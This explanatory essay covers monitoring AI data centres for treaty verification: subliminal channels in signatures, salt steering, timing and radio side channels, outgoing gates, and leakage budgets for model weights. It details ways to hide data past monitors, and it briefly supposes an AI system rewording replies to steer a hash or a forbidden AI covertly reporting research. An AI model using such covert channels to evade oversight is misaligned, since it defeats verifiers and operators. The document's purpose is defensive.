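Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, found this problem in a plan for nuclear arms control. Simmons (1998) recounts in *The history of subliminal channels* that in 1978 the United States was considering a way for the Soviet Union to count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Trucks would keep moving 100 missiles among the silos, sometimes carrying dummies instead, so that a surprise attack would have to destroy every silo.

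ScienceBlogs' *The mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) retells Simmons's account of the equipment, which was meant to check compliance with the SALT II treaty. Each silo would contain a sealed unit with sensors, a transmitter and a cryptographic module built by the Soviets. When Moscow sent a query, the unit would transmit "missile" or "no missile" with a cryptographic checksum to prove the answer was genuine. Moscow would count the answers, but only the Americans would know which silo each came from.

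The plan was safe for the United States only if each message carried just that single bit. Simmons realised that the Soviet module could hide more in the checksum. Ten bits are enough to identify one silo in the field, according to *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering. With ten hidden bits in every answer, Moscow could have worked out which silos held missiles.

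According to ScienceBlogs, experts had already approved the protocol when Simmons saw it. The National Security Agency accepted that the trick worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent in practice. The United States never used the system, which Simmons attributed to its cost. Some details of the story are uncertain. One reader of the blog objected that SALT II didn't require a cut in Minuteman missiles. Simmons may have confused them with the MX, another American missile, but the flaw is the same for either type.

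A verifier's recorder in a rival's data centre would be in much the same position as the Soviet module. A later arms control arrangement avoided the problem for missiles. As *Nuclear Command and Control* describes it, the Russians could name 20 silos and the Americans would uncover them for satellites to photograph, so no device on American soil had to send a signed message. Satellites can't see what a data centre is computing, so a recorder there would still have to send messages.

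### How a signature hides extra bits

*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) calls the party with the monitoring device on its territory the host. The host receives the decryption key in advance and uses it to confirm that the text of each message from the device is exactly what the parties agreed to send.

Suppose, though, that the device can encrypt each message in two ways that decrypt to the same text. It sends one version to signal a 0 and the other to signal a 1. The receiver learns the hidden bit from which version arrives, while the host finds nothing wrong with the text. Simmons called this a subliminal channel. A choice among four equally valid versions carries two bits, and a choice among 1,024 carries ten, enough to identify one silo among 1,024.

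Many signature schemes allow a vast number of valid signatures for the same message. In the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), once a US government standard, the signer draws a new random number for each signature. The signature depends on that number, but anyone checking it with the public key will find it valid whichever number the signer drew. A rigged device could choose the number so that the signature encodes hidden data, and an observer would see only another random-looking signature.

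Simmons measured how much hidden data two signature schemes of this kind could carry. About a third of the bits in a signed message carry the message, and another third protect it against forgery. The rest are unused, so they can carry a hidden message as long as the open one. A mathematician broke one of the schemes within a week of Simmons's talk. DSA is based on the other, which Taher Elgamal designed.

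The receiver needs a secret agreed in advance to read the hidden message. In the early channels this was the signer's private key, so the receiver could also forge the signer's messages. Simmons treats this as a weakness in *A Secure Subliminal Channel (?)* and proposes a scheme that avoids it. If a compute log had this weakness, a verifier who could read a spying recorder's hidden messages could also fabricate evidence that the prover had cheated.

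DSA made hidden messages easier to send. Simmons's *Subliminal Channels in the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA)* (1993) describes a wide channel that uses the whole random number used to make each signature, but requires the receiver to know the private key. It also describes two narrow channels that don't let the receiver forge signatures, but need a lot of computation by either the sender or the receiver. Simmons concluded that DSA was "the most hospitable setting for subliminal communications discovered to date". He later estimated that the capacity of such channels had grown from a couple of bits to potentially a couple of hundred bits per signature.

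The narrow channels matter to a defender because they show that a sender needs very little freedom to hide data in a message. A device can try one random number after another until the signature contains the secret bits. Each extra bit doubles the average number of attempts, so ten bits take about 1,000 attempts, which a chip can make almost instantly, while a hundred bits would take far too many to be practical.

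### Signatures with only one valid form

*Nuclear Command and Control* proposes a completely deterministic signature scheme, such as RSA, as the remedy. A toy example shows why it works. Suppose an RSA public key consists of 33 and 3, and a message has a hash of 5. A valid signature is a number below 33 whose cube leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. The cube of 14 is 2,744, or 83 × 33 + 5, so 14 is valid, and no other number below 33 works.

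A rigged device must therefore send either 14 or an invalid signature, and anyone with the public key can detect an invalid signature before the message leaves the site. Because there is only one valid signature, the device can't hide a bit by choosing between several. Real keys replace 33 with a number of more than 600 digits, so that nobody without the private key can work out the signature.

Random padding could reopen the channel. A common version of RSA mixes it into each signature, so the agreement must specify a version without it. The device's key is another risk, because the device chooses it at random and the public half leaves the site. A rigged device could hide data in the public key, or create a malformed key that gives some messages several valid signatures. The parties should have the device generate its key before the site holds any secrets, and check that the key is well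 formed. Designers of seismic sensors for monitoring a nuclear test ban also restricted when keys could be generated, but for another reason. Each sensor would generate its keys only after both sides had sealed it, so that neither could later blame a forged message on a defector.

Other schemes replace the random number with one the device calculates from its private key and the message by a fixed rule, so an honest device always produces the same signature for the same message. This gives weaker assurance, because only someone with the private key can check that the device followed the rule. Anyone else would see a valid signature even if the device had used a different number. The prover would be in the same position as Simmons's host, who could confirm that a message decrypted as expected but not that the device had only one way to encrypt it.

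Inspectors could ask the device to sign a test message twice and compare the signatures. This would expose a crude fraud, but a rigged device could behave properly during tests. The comparison isn't possible in normal use because every record has a new counter and time, so the device never signs the same message twice.

The new quantum-resistant standards, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, are deterministic only in this weaker sense, and a large quantum computer could break RSA. Simmons describes an older practice that suggests a compromise. In systems that used the same key to write and read messages, the host received each key right after it was used and then checked the message. A recorder could similarly sign with a new key each day and give the prover the previous day's key. The prover would recompute all 1,440 of that day's root signatures and check that each followed the rule. It couldn't use the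 old key to rewrite the log, because the verifier would already hold that day's roots.

Simmons warned that checking a long message afterwards might leave an unacceptable risk of covert communication. A check made a day later may still deter a verifier that fears exposure, but it won't deter an intruder who needs to succeed only once.

### How long a model would take to leak

If the parties can't rule out hidden bits, they can limit the number of signatures that leave the site. The simplest safe estimate of how much could leak treats every byte of a signature as hidden data. This overstates the capacity of a valid conventional 64-byte signature, since the random number accounts for only about half of the signature, but it also covers the case where nobody checks signatures before they leave.

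Suppose every accelerator in the example fleet sends its signature out once a minute. Together they send

200,000 × 64 bytes = 12.8 megabytes a minute,

or about 1.7 megabits a second. A model with a trillion weights takes up 1 terabyte at one byte per weight, which is 8 × 10¹² bits. At that rate it could leave in about 54 days.

If the accelerators' signatures stay inside and only one signed root leaves each minute, the rate falls to 64 bytes a minute, or 8.5 bits a second. Leaking the same model would then take about 30,000 years. Counting the root's 32 bytes as hidden data too would cut this to about 20,000 years.

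Quantum-resistant signatures are larger, so they make the difference between the two arrangements more important. The table uses the smallest standard version of each.

| Signature | Bytes | Time to leak 1 TB if every accelerator's signature leaves | Time if only the root's signature leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 64 | 54 days | 30,000 years |
| ML-DSA | 2,420 | 34 hours | 790 years |
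| SLH-DSA | 7,856 | 11 hours | 240 years |

Zero-knowledge proofs need the same scrutiny, because they contain random values to hide the weights. If every byte of FlashProve's 19-megabyte proofs were hidden data, 288 proofs a day could carry 1 terabyte out of the site in about six months. A verifier's machine there could check the proofs and send out only the result.

These rates matter most at a site with little other traffic, such as one used only for training or military work. If the example fleet serves customers, it already sends out about 600 gigabits a second, enough to send the whole model in 13 seconds. Attestations would add almost nothing to the risk of a leak there, and the main task is to check the replies to customers.

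### Secrets small enough to fit

A limit that protects a terabyte of weights does little to protect a secret of a few kilobytes. The sizes below are illustrative, and the times assume one conventional signature on a root each minute.

| Secret | Size | Time to leak |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 32 bytes | One signature |
| Message of 200 characters | 200 bytes | 4 minutes |
| Two-page description of a training technique | 6 kilobytes | 94 minutes |
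| Compressed code for the technique | 100 kilobytes | 26 hours |
| Small adapter for an existing model | 2 megabytes | 22 days |

Losing a key can be as serious as losing the weights. A thief who has already copied an encrypted backup of a model needs only the 32-byte key to decrypt it. Operators should therefore keep encrypted copies inside the site as well, or store the key in hardware that won't release it. A recorder's own signing key is also small, and cryptographers have shown that a rigged DSA device could leak its private key in two signatures.

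The figures are just as concerning if the operator is the sender. A secret experiment may produce a training technique that the operator can describe in two pages and use at an unmonitored site. The operator may even need to learn only whether the technique worked, which takes one bit.

Sending roots less often does little to protect small secrets. Even at one root an hour, a single signature can carry a key, and the verifier has to wait longer to learn of a violation. Cankaya assumes a leakage budget of only a few bits for confidential data such as weights, and one randomised signature could exceed that many times over. Small secrets can be protected only by removing the sender's choices, so a scheme that allows only one valid signature per message is worth using even when only roots are sent.

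The rest of the message could also carry secret data. Simmons observed that almost any redundant information, including the codes that detect transmission errors, might serve as a hidden channel. Cankaya warns of hidden data in "unverifiable free fields". A safe message contains only values that a second machine could compute from the same data. The time can follow a fixed schedule, and the counter must rise by one. The root is harder to reproduce because it depends on the salts.

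### Salts that nobody can choose

Sandia's researchers didn't face this difficulty with their treaty sensors, because both states may see earthquake readings in full. Simmons's 1988 paper, *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, describes a solution that links two or more authentication channels, so that each party has to trust only the part it contributed. No party has to keep any of the data secret from the others. A compute log, however, has to hide customers' conversations from the verifier with salts, which somebody has to choose.

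Changing a record's salt changes the record's hash and therefore the root, even though the salt doesn't leave the site with the root. A rigged recorder could try different salts until the root contained the bits it wanted. The CPU in Amodo Design's memory-wiping test could compute about 2.5 billion hashes a minute. Each new salt requires recomputing about 30 hashes to reach the root, so that CPU could try about 80 million salts a minute and control about 26 bits of each root. It could leak a 256-bit key in ten minutes, even if the signature on the root had only one valid form. A thousand such CPUs would control only ten more bits of each root.

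Removing the salts would close this channel but let readers guess short messages from their hashes. A better option is to derive every salt from a seed that the parties fix in advance:

1. Before recording starts, the prover picks a secret random number and sends the verifier a hash of it.
2. The verifier replies with a random number of its own. The seed is the hash of the two numbers together. The prover can't steer the seed, because it committed to its number first, and the verifier can't calculate the seed without the prover's number.
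3. For each field that needs a salt, the recorder hashes the seed with the device ID, the counter and the name of the field. The result is the salt.
4. Before a root leaves, a separate machine with the same seed and data recomputes the hashes and the root. If its root differs, the message stays inside.

These salts are as unpredictable as random ones to anyone without the seed, so the hashes hide the data equally well, but the recorder can no longer choose the salts. The prover can run the checking machine to guard against a recorder that leaks data. The verifier needs its own checking machine to guard against a cheating prover, and that machine must be sealed inside the site so that it can't pass on the seed or the data.

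The machine must check every record, because a random sample would almost certainly miss tampering. A sender could hide a key by altering the salts of about ten records, and 288 random checks among the day's 288 million records would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding one of them. Recomputing the hashes takes far less computation than repeating the AI work. One hashing circuit on an FPGA can handle the fleet's output tokens, which total only about 10 gigabits a second, and a second circuit could handle the inputs.

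With fixed salts, the only remaining way to steer the root is to change the data. For example, an AI system could change the hash of its output by rewording a reply. It would have to predict the hash to exploit this, so the seed must be kept off the machines that run AI models. A cheating operator, however, knows the seed and could send the fleet a few dummy requests until the root had the desired value. To counter this, the verifier could supply a new random number every minute, after the records are final, and the recorder would hash it together with the root before signing. The operator would then have to choose its data without knowing what the outgoing message would be.

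The seed is a small secret worth stealing, because anyone who obtained it could calculate every salt and start guessing short messages from any record hashes stored abroad. Changing the seed daily limits the damage to one day's records. When the verifier challenges a record, the prover should reveal the seed only inside the closed audit environment, where the machines can confirm that the salt was correct.

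Even when a message has no free bits, its sender can hide data in small changes to its timing or to the brightness of the light signal carrying it, and no signature scheme can prevent this.

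## Controlling what leaves an airgapped data centre

The equipment on an outgoing link has to remove any data hidden in the timing of messages or in the light that carries them. Walls, filters and guards have to stop data from leaving by any other path. Some data will still leak whatever the parties do, so they also have to agree on how much leakage they can accept.

### Routes for the attestations

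If the example fleet sends out only one signed root a minute, each 96-byte message could leave by any of four routes.

| Route | Delay | Can challenges come in the same way? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live two-way link | Seconds | Yes | Gives outside hackers a path to machines inside |
| One-way link | Seconds | No | The sender never learns whether a message arrived |
| Scheduled batches | Minutes to a day | Only on a two-way link | A cheater gains time before anyone can notice |
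| Media carried by inspectors | Days | Yes, if inspectors bring them | Devices can hide extra data, and people can take bribes |

A live link is the most convenient option, but attackers can target any machine that accepts data from outside. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which is meant to protect AI models from the most capable states, leaves open whether a long-distance link can be secured against such an attacker, even with several encryption devices in a row.

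A data diode is hardware that lets data pass in only one direction. A simple optical version has a laser only at the sending end and a detector only at the receiving end. A diode that points outwards stops hackers from sending commands into the site, but doesn't limit what leaves. Ordinary network software also waits for a reply to confirm each delivery, but the diode blocks replies. The recorder would therefore have to send every message several times, which adds little traffic at 96 bytes per message, and the receiver could use the counter to detect any message that never arrived.

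Scheduled batches can travel over either kind of link. The site sends a fixed-length message at fixed times, whatever has happened inside, so the timing carries no information.

The root for a whole day and its signature total 192 characters, so inspectors could carry them out on a postcard. Paper is safer than a memory card, because a card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte, enough for a trillion-parameter model. Bringing devices in is also risky. A 2024 report on securing model weights by the research organisation RAND describes a $180 USB cable that lets an attacker take full remote control of a device.

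For routine roots, scheduled batches over a one-way link seem the best choice. Inspectors could carry paper copies to settle disputes over lost messages.

### Challenges across the airgap

A strictly outgoing link makes verification difficult, because the verifier needs to specify which records it wants checked and send fresh random numbers to prove that the messages it receives are new.

Counters and clocks can partly replace the random numbers. If each message has the next counter value and arrives on time, the verifier knows that it isn't a repeat of an old one, but not when the recorder made it. An operator could set a recorder's clock forward, feed it a week of invented traffic, and release the correctly signed and numbered messages on schedule while the accelerators do something else. If each message has to include an unpredictable number that the verifier chose a minute earlier, nobody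 can prepare it more than a minute ahead.

Cankaya therefore proposes a separate diode for incoming messages, with optical splitters on both sides so that the prover can watch for any signal travelling backwards.

Together, the two links connect the site to the outside in both directions. Their advantage over an ordinary connection is that each can be restricted to one short message format, and the prover can monitor or cut each one separately.

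An incoming number might also be a command that switches on a hidden function in the verifier's recorder. To prevent this, the prover could mix each incoming number with a secret number it had already committed to, as with the seed for the salts, and pass only the result to the recorder.

A site that serves the public can't tightly restrict incoming data, because customers may write anything in a prompt. Cankaya and colleagues accept this and set no limit on hidden messages coming in. An accomplice posing as a customer could therefore send instructions to a secret program inside, so the defence has to concentrate on outgoing data.

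### Cankaya's outgoing gate

Cankaya's outgoing gate lets the prover check every report from the verifier's network tap without being able to forge one:

1. The tap hashes a group of packets and sends the hash down an optical fibre. It doesn't add the time, because the last digits of a precise time could hide data.
2. A passive splitter, made of fibres fused together, gives the prover an identical copy of the signal.
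3. The prover hashes its own copy of the traffic and confirms that the tap's hash is correct.
4. The prover's equipment converts the light to electricity and back, as at the exit of the audit environment, which removes signals hidden in its colour or brightness.
5. The equipment holds the hashes and sends them on in batches, which removes any message in their original timing.
6. Another splitter returns a copy of the outgoing batch to the verifier's device, which confirms that the prover changed nothing.
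7. Both sides store the hashes and note when they arrived.

Cankaya would allow batches to leave at fixed or random times. A fixed schedule seems safer, because a prover that chose the "random" times could use them to signal to an accomplice outside.

The prover should compare the hashes before releasing a batch, because this stops a rigged message from leaving, whereas a later comparison only detects the leak. The comparison doesn't cover signatures, so any that pass through the gate should come from a scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message and key.

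Each side still has to trust its own electronics. The verifier relies on its tap, and the prover relies on its hashing machine and the equipment that re-sends the light. Even this trust is hard to establish, because turning light into bits takes a sophisticated processor, and according to Cankaya, a security agency needs years to secure the supply chain for one.

Both sides must also trust the splitters and diodes. Cankaya suggests making these easy to swap, so that either side can take one to a laboratory without warning. Both sides also rely on guards and inspections to keep other cables out of the building.

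If the verifier's device detects that the prover has altered a batch, it needs a way to alert the verifier, but the prover controls what leaves the data centre. The verifier, who is outside, would notice missing messages or invalid signatures, but Cankaya lists a secure alarm channel among the questions that still need research.

### Customer traffic

A site that serves customers also needs a gate for its replies, mainly to stop the prover from smuggling out results. Cankaya and colleagues propose a gate that overwrites packet headers with random values, because fixed values, though easier to check, would make connections predictable enough for outsiders to hijack. The two sides generate the random values jointly, as they do when selecting records to check, so that neither side can pick them alone. They prepare the values in bulk so that no packet has to wait.

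Timing is harder to control. If the gate releases packets every 10 milliseconds on a 100-gigabit link, up to 625,000 small packets could pass in each interval. The prover could signal about 19 bits per interval, or 1.9 kilobits a second, by varying the number of packets. The order of packets from different connections could carry far more information. The gate can remove most of this leakage by releasing a fixed number of packets for each connection in a fixed order. The prover could then signal mainly by opening and closing connections.

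The largest leak is in the replies. If replay tolerates small rounding differences, an operator can hide about 0.1 bits in each token. For 200,000 accelerators at full load, Cankaya and colleagues estimate a total of about 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a 1-terabyte model in under three days.

Replay that reproduces every output exactly would close this channel. Alternatively, the gate could receive a short list of likely tokens and choose one itself, adding enough noise to hide the rounding differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would add less than 0.02% to the time per token. Until one of these methods works at scale, strict limits on the attestation link would protect a customer-facing site from a spying verifier but would barely slow a cheating operator.

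### Leakage budgets

Even a gate that works perfectly can leak information through deliberate errors, as the audit environment can. A rigged tap could send a wrong hash so that the prover blocks the message, and the missing message would be a signal to the verifier. Sending an error notice in its place wouldn't stop the leak, because the verifier could still tell a minute with a fault from a normal one.

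The parties therefore need to limit faults here too, and they must count each fault as more than one leaked bit, because the tap can time its failures. If they tolerate one fault a month and a message leaves every minute, the tap can fail at any of 43,200 moments, so a single fault can carry about 15 bits. At that rate, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in 17 months. With hourly messages it would take 27 months, and with daily messages more than four years. Sending fewer, larger batches therefore reduces how much each fault can leak.

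The prover can also leak data through failures, by cutting off replies to customers and blaming the hardware. Cankaya and colleagues estimate from Meta's published figures for training on H100s that 200,000 accelerators would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. If a reply can be up to 8,000 tokens long, the point where it breaks off can encode about 13 bits, so faking failures at that rate could leak roughly 1.2 kilobits a day. A two-page description of a training technique would take more than five weeks to leak. The verifier could look for unusual failure rates, or the gate could add fake failures at random to mask the signal.

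The parties need one budget for leaks to the verifier and another for leaks from the machines to the prover's own people outside. The verifier budget is only the few bits that Cankaya allows. Some proposals allow thousands of bits per second to reach the prover's people, because preventing those leaks entirely would be very expensive.

### Radio, sound, pipes and people

The gate controls only the fibre that passes through it. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) considers other ways data could leave if the operator has hidden transmitters in its own equipment. It proposes defences that would surround each unit of eight Nvidia racks.

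| Route | Main defences |
|---|---|
| Radio | A sheet-metal enclosure, a jammer inside it, and antennas that listen for unexpected signals |
| Sound and vibration | Metal sheets and air gaps between racks, vibration-absorbing mounts, added noise, microphones |
| Power lines | Filters that pass the supply current and block higher frequencies, plus added noise |
| Cooling lines | Earthed pipes, and a transparent tank where the water falls through air |
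| People | Guards, cameras, controlled entry, and inspectors from several organisations who watch one another |

Jamming makes a hidden signal harder for the verifier to detect, but the verifier produces the noise and can subtract it from its sensor readings. In one demonstration with ordinary radios, this removed all but about one part in 8,000 of the noise power. The verifier can also switch the jammer off briefly to listen, at times the operator can't predict.

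Inspectors would look for hardware that has no legitimate use in a server, such as an ultrasonic transmitter or an undeclared fibre. They could X-ray some parts and take a few racks apart. If 10% of racks contained a hidden transmitter and a full teardown always found it, ten random teardowns would have about a 65% chance of exposing the scheme. MIRI is unsure whether teardowns would find the best-hidden devices.

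### The Shannon–Hartley limit

The defences try to make any hidden channel slow. The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the maximum rate at which a noisy channel can carry data:

C = B log₂(1 + SNR).

Here *C* is the rate in bits per second, *B* is the width of the available frequency range in hertz, and SNR is the signal power divided by the noise power. A wider range lets the sender change the signal more often, and less noise lets the receiver distinguish more signal levels.

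If a power cable's filter lets through a 10,000-hertz range of frequencies, and signal and noise are equally strong, the cable can carry up to 10,000 bits a second (10,000 × log₂ 2). If the signal is 100 times stronger than the noise, the limit rises to about 67,000. If jamming and monitoring force the sender to keep the signal at a thousandth of the noise's strength, the limit falls to about 14. A unit of eight racks has 64 such cables, so together they could still carry about 900 bits a second.

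Radio offers a much wider range of frequencies, so the signal has to be weaker still. To keep leakage across a band a billion hertz wide below 1 kilobit a second, the signal reaching a receiver must have less than a millionth of the noise's power. Some existing enclosures weaken radio signals by a factor of ten billion, but AI racks need large openings for air, power and fibre. MIRI therefore combines a cheaper enclosure with jamming.

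The formula gives an upper limit, which real transmitters don't reach. That limit is only as reliable as the estimate of how strong a signal the operator could send without being noticed. RAND found that experts disagreed widely about how feasible such side-channel attacks are.

### What a few kilobits a second can carry

MIRI aims to keep covert leakage to single-digit kilobits a second. It calculates that leaking a model with 70 billion parameters at 5 kilobits a second would take over three years. This is correct if each parameter takes up one byte, because the model's 5.6 × 10¹¹ bits would then take 112 million seconds, or about three and a half years, to leak. On the same assumption, leaking a trillion-parameter model at 1 kilobit a second would take about 250 years.

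| Data | Size | At 1 kilobit a second | At 5 kilobits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 32 bytes | 0.3 seconds | 0.05 seconds |
| Two-page description of a training technique | 6 kilobytes | 48 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Small adapter for an existing model | 2 megabytes | 4.4 hours | 53 minutes |
| Model with 70 billion parameters | 70 gigabytes | 18 years | 3.5 years |
| Model with a trillion parameters | 1 terabyte | 250 years | 51 years |

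The times for leaking a whole model assume that only one unit leaks. The example fleet would fill about 350 eight-rack units, and if each leaked 5 kilobits a second, the total would be 1.75 megabits a second. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model could leak out in about 53 days. The operator would need hidden equipment in hundreds of units, so random inspections would be much more likely to find it. Even so, the parties should set a limit for the whole building as well as for each unit.

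The target also does little to stop secret work whose result is text. A token takes about 17 bits, so 5 kilobits a second can carry nearly 300 tokens a second, or 25 million a day, which is more than enough for a forbidden AI system to report its research findings. Cankaya and colleagues conclude for this reason that the verifier must also check how the accelerators' time is used.

### Cost and evidence

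MIRI estimates that the parts would cost between $35,000 and $150,000 per eight-rack unit, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks. For the example fleet, that comes to between $12 million and $53 million. The range is wide partly because manufacturers make suitable power filters to order, largely by hand, so nobody knows what the filters would cost in bulk.

The estimate leaves out the cost of guards and inspections. At $4 million a rack, an inspection that takes ten racks apart could destroy $40 million of equipment, as much as the defences might cost.

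These figures come from a three-week desk study and have not been tested at full scale. MIRI expects states would want to build a prototype and have experts attack it before relying on the design. Physics supports the claim that enough shielding and noise can slow any channel, but it is only a plausible guess that a working data centre can achieve this for under 1% of its cost.

### Guidance on protecting model weights

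Developers face a similar problem when they protect model weights from thieves. RAND's 2024 report identified 38 ways to steal weights, including digital access to airgapped networks. It also defined five security levels, the highest of which, Security Level 5 (SL5), is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes an SL5 design for running trained models, with strictly separated systems and one-way data diodes.

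The draft SL5 standard requires much of the same physical protection as MIRI's design, including radio shielding, conditioned power and a ban on wireless devices. At least two authorised people must be present in the protected areas at all times. Systems that handle the weights sit in a "weight enclave", and hardware limits how fast data can leave it, even if nobody detects a theft.

Thiergart and colleagues leave the exact cap to each organisation, which should base it on the size of its models and the attackers it expects. A cap of about 25 kilobits a second would make leaking a whole 1-terabyte model take ten years. One signed root a minute uses 13 bits a second. The example fleet's complete records would need 5.3 megabits a second, over 200 times the cap, so they would have to stay inside the data centre.

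The cap on outgoing data works only if the weights are much larger than everything that legitimately needs to leave. The draft suggests reducing the output, for example by removing a model's reasoning from its replies before they leave the data centre. Larger transfers must travel on encrypted physical media. Encryption would be a poor choice for attestations, because the prover needs to see exactly what the verifier receives.

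A compute log would also conflict with the draft as written. The draft lets data leave a weight enclave at a limited rate, but only for the developer's wider SL5 network, which must have no external connections. A live feed of roots to a rival state would therefore need an exception, even if it ran through a data diode. Without an exception, inspectors would have to carry the roots out.

Neither a cap on outgoing data nor a data diode does much to contain ideas, because an engineer who understands a new training technique can leave the building and share it. RAND has since extended its framework to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. These are harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories.
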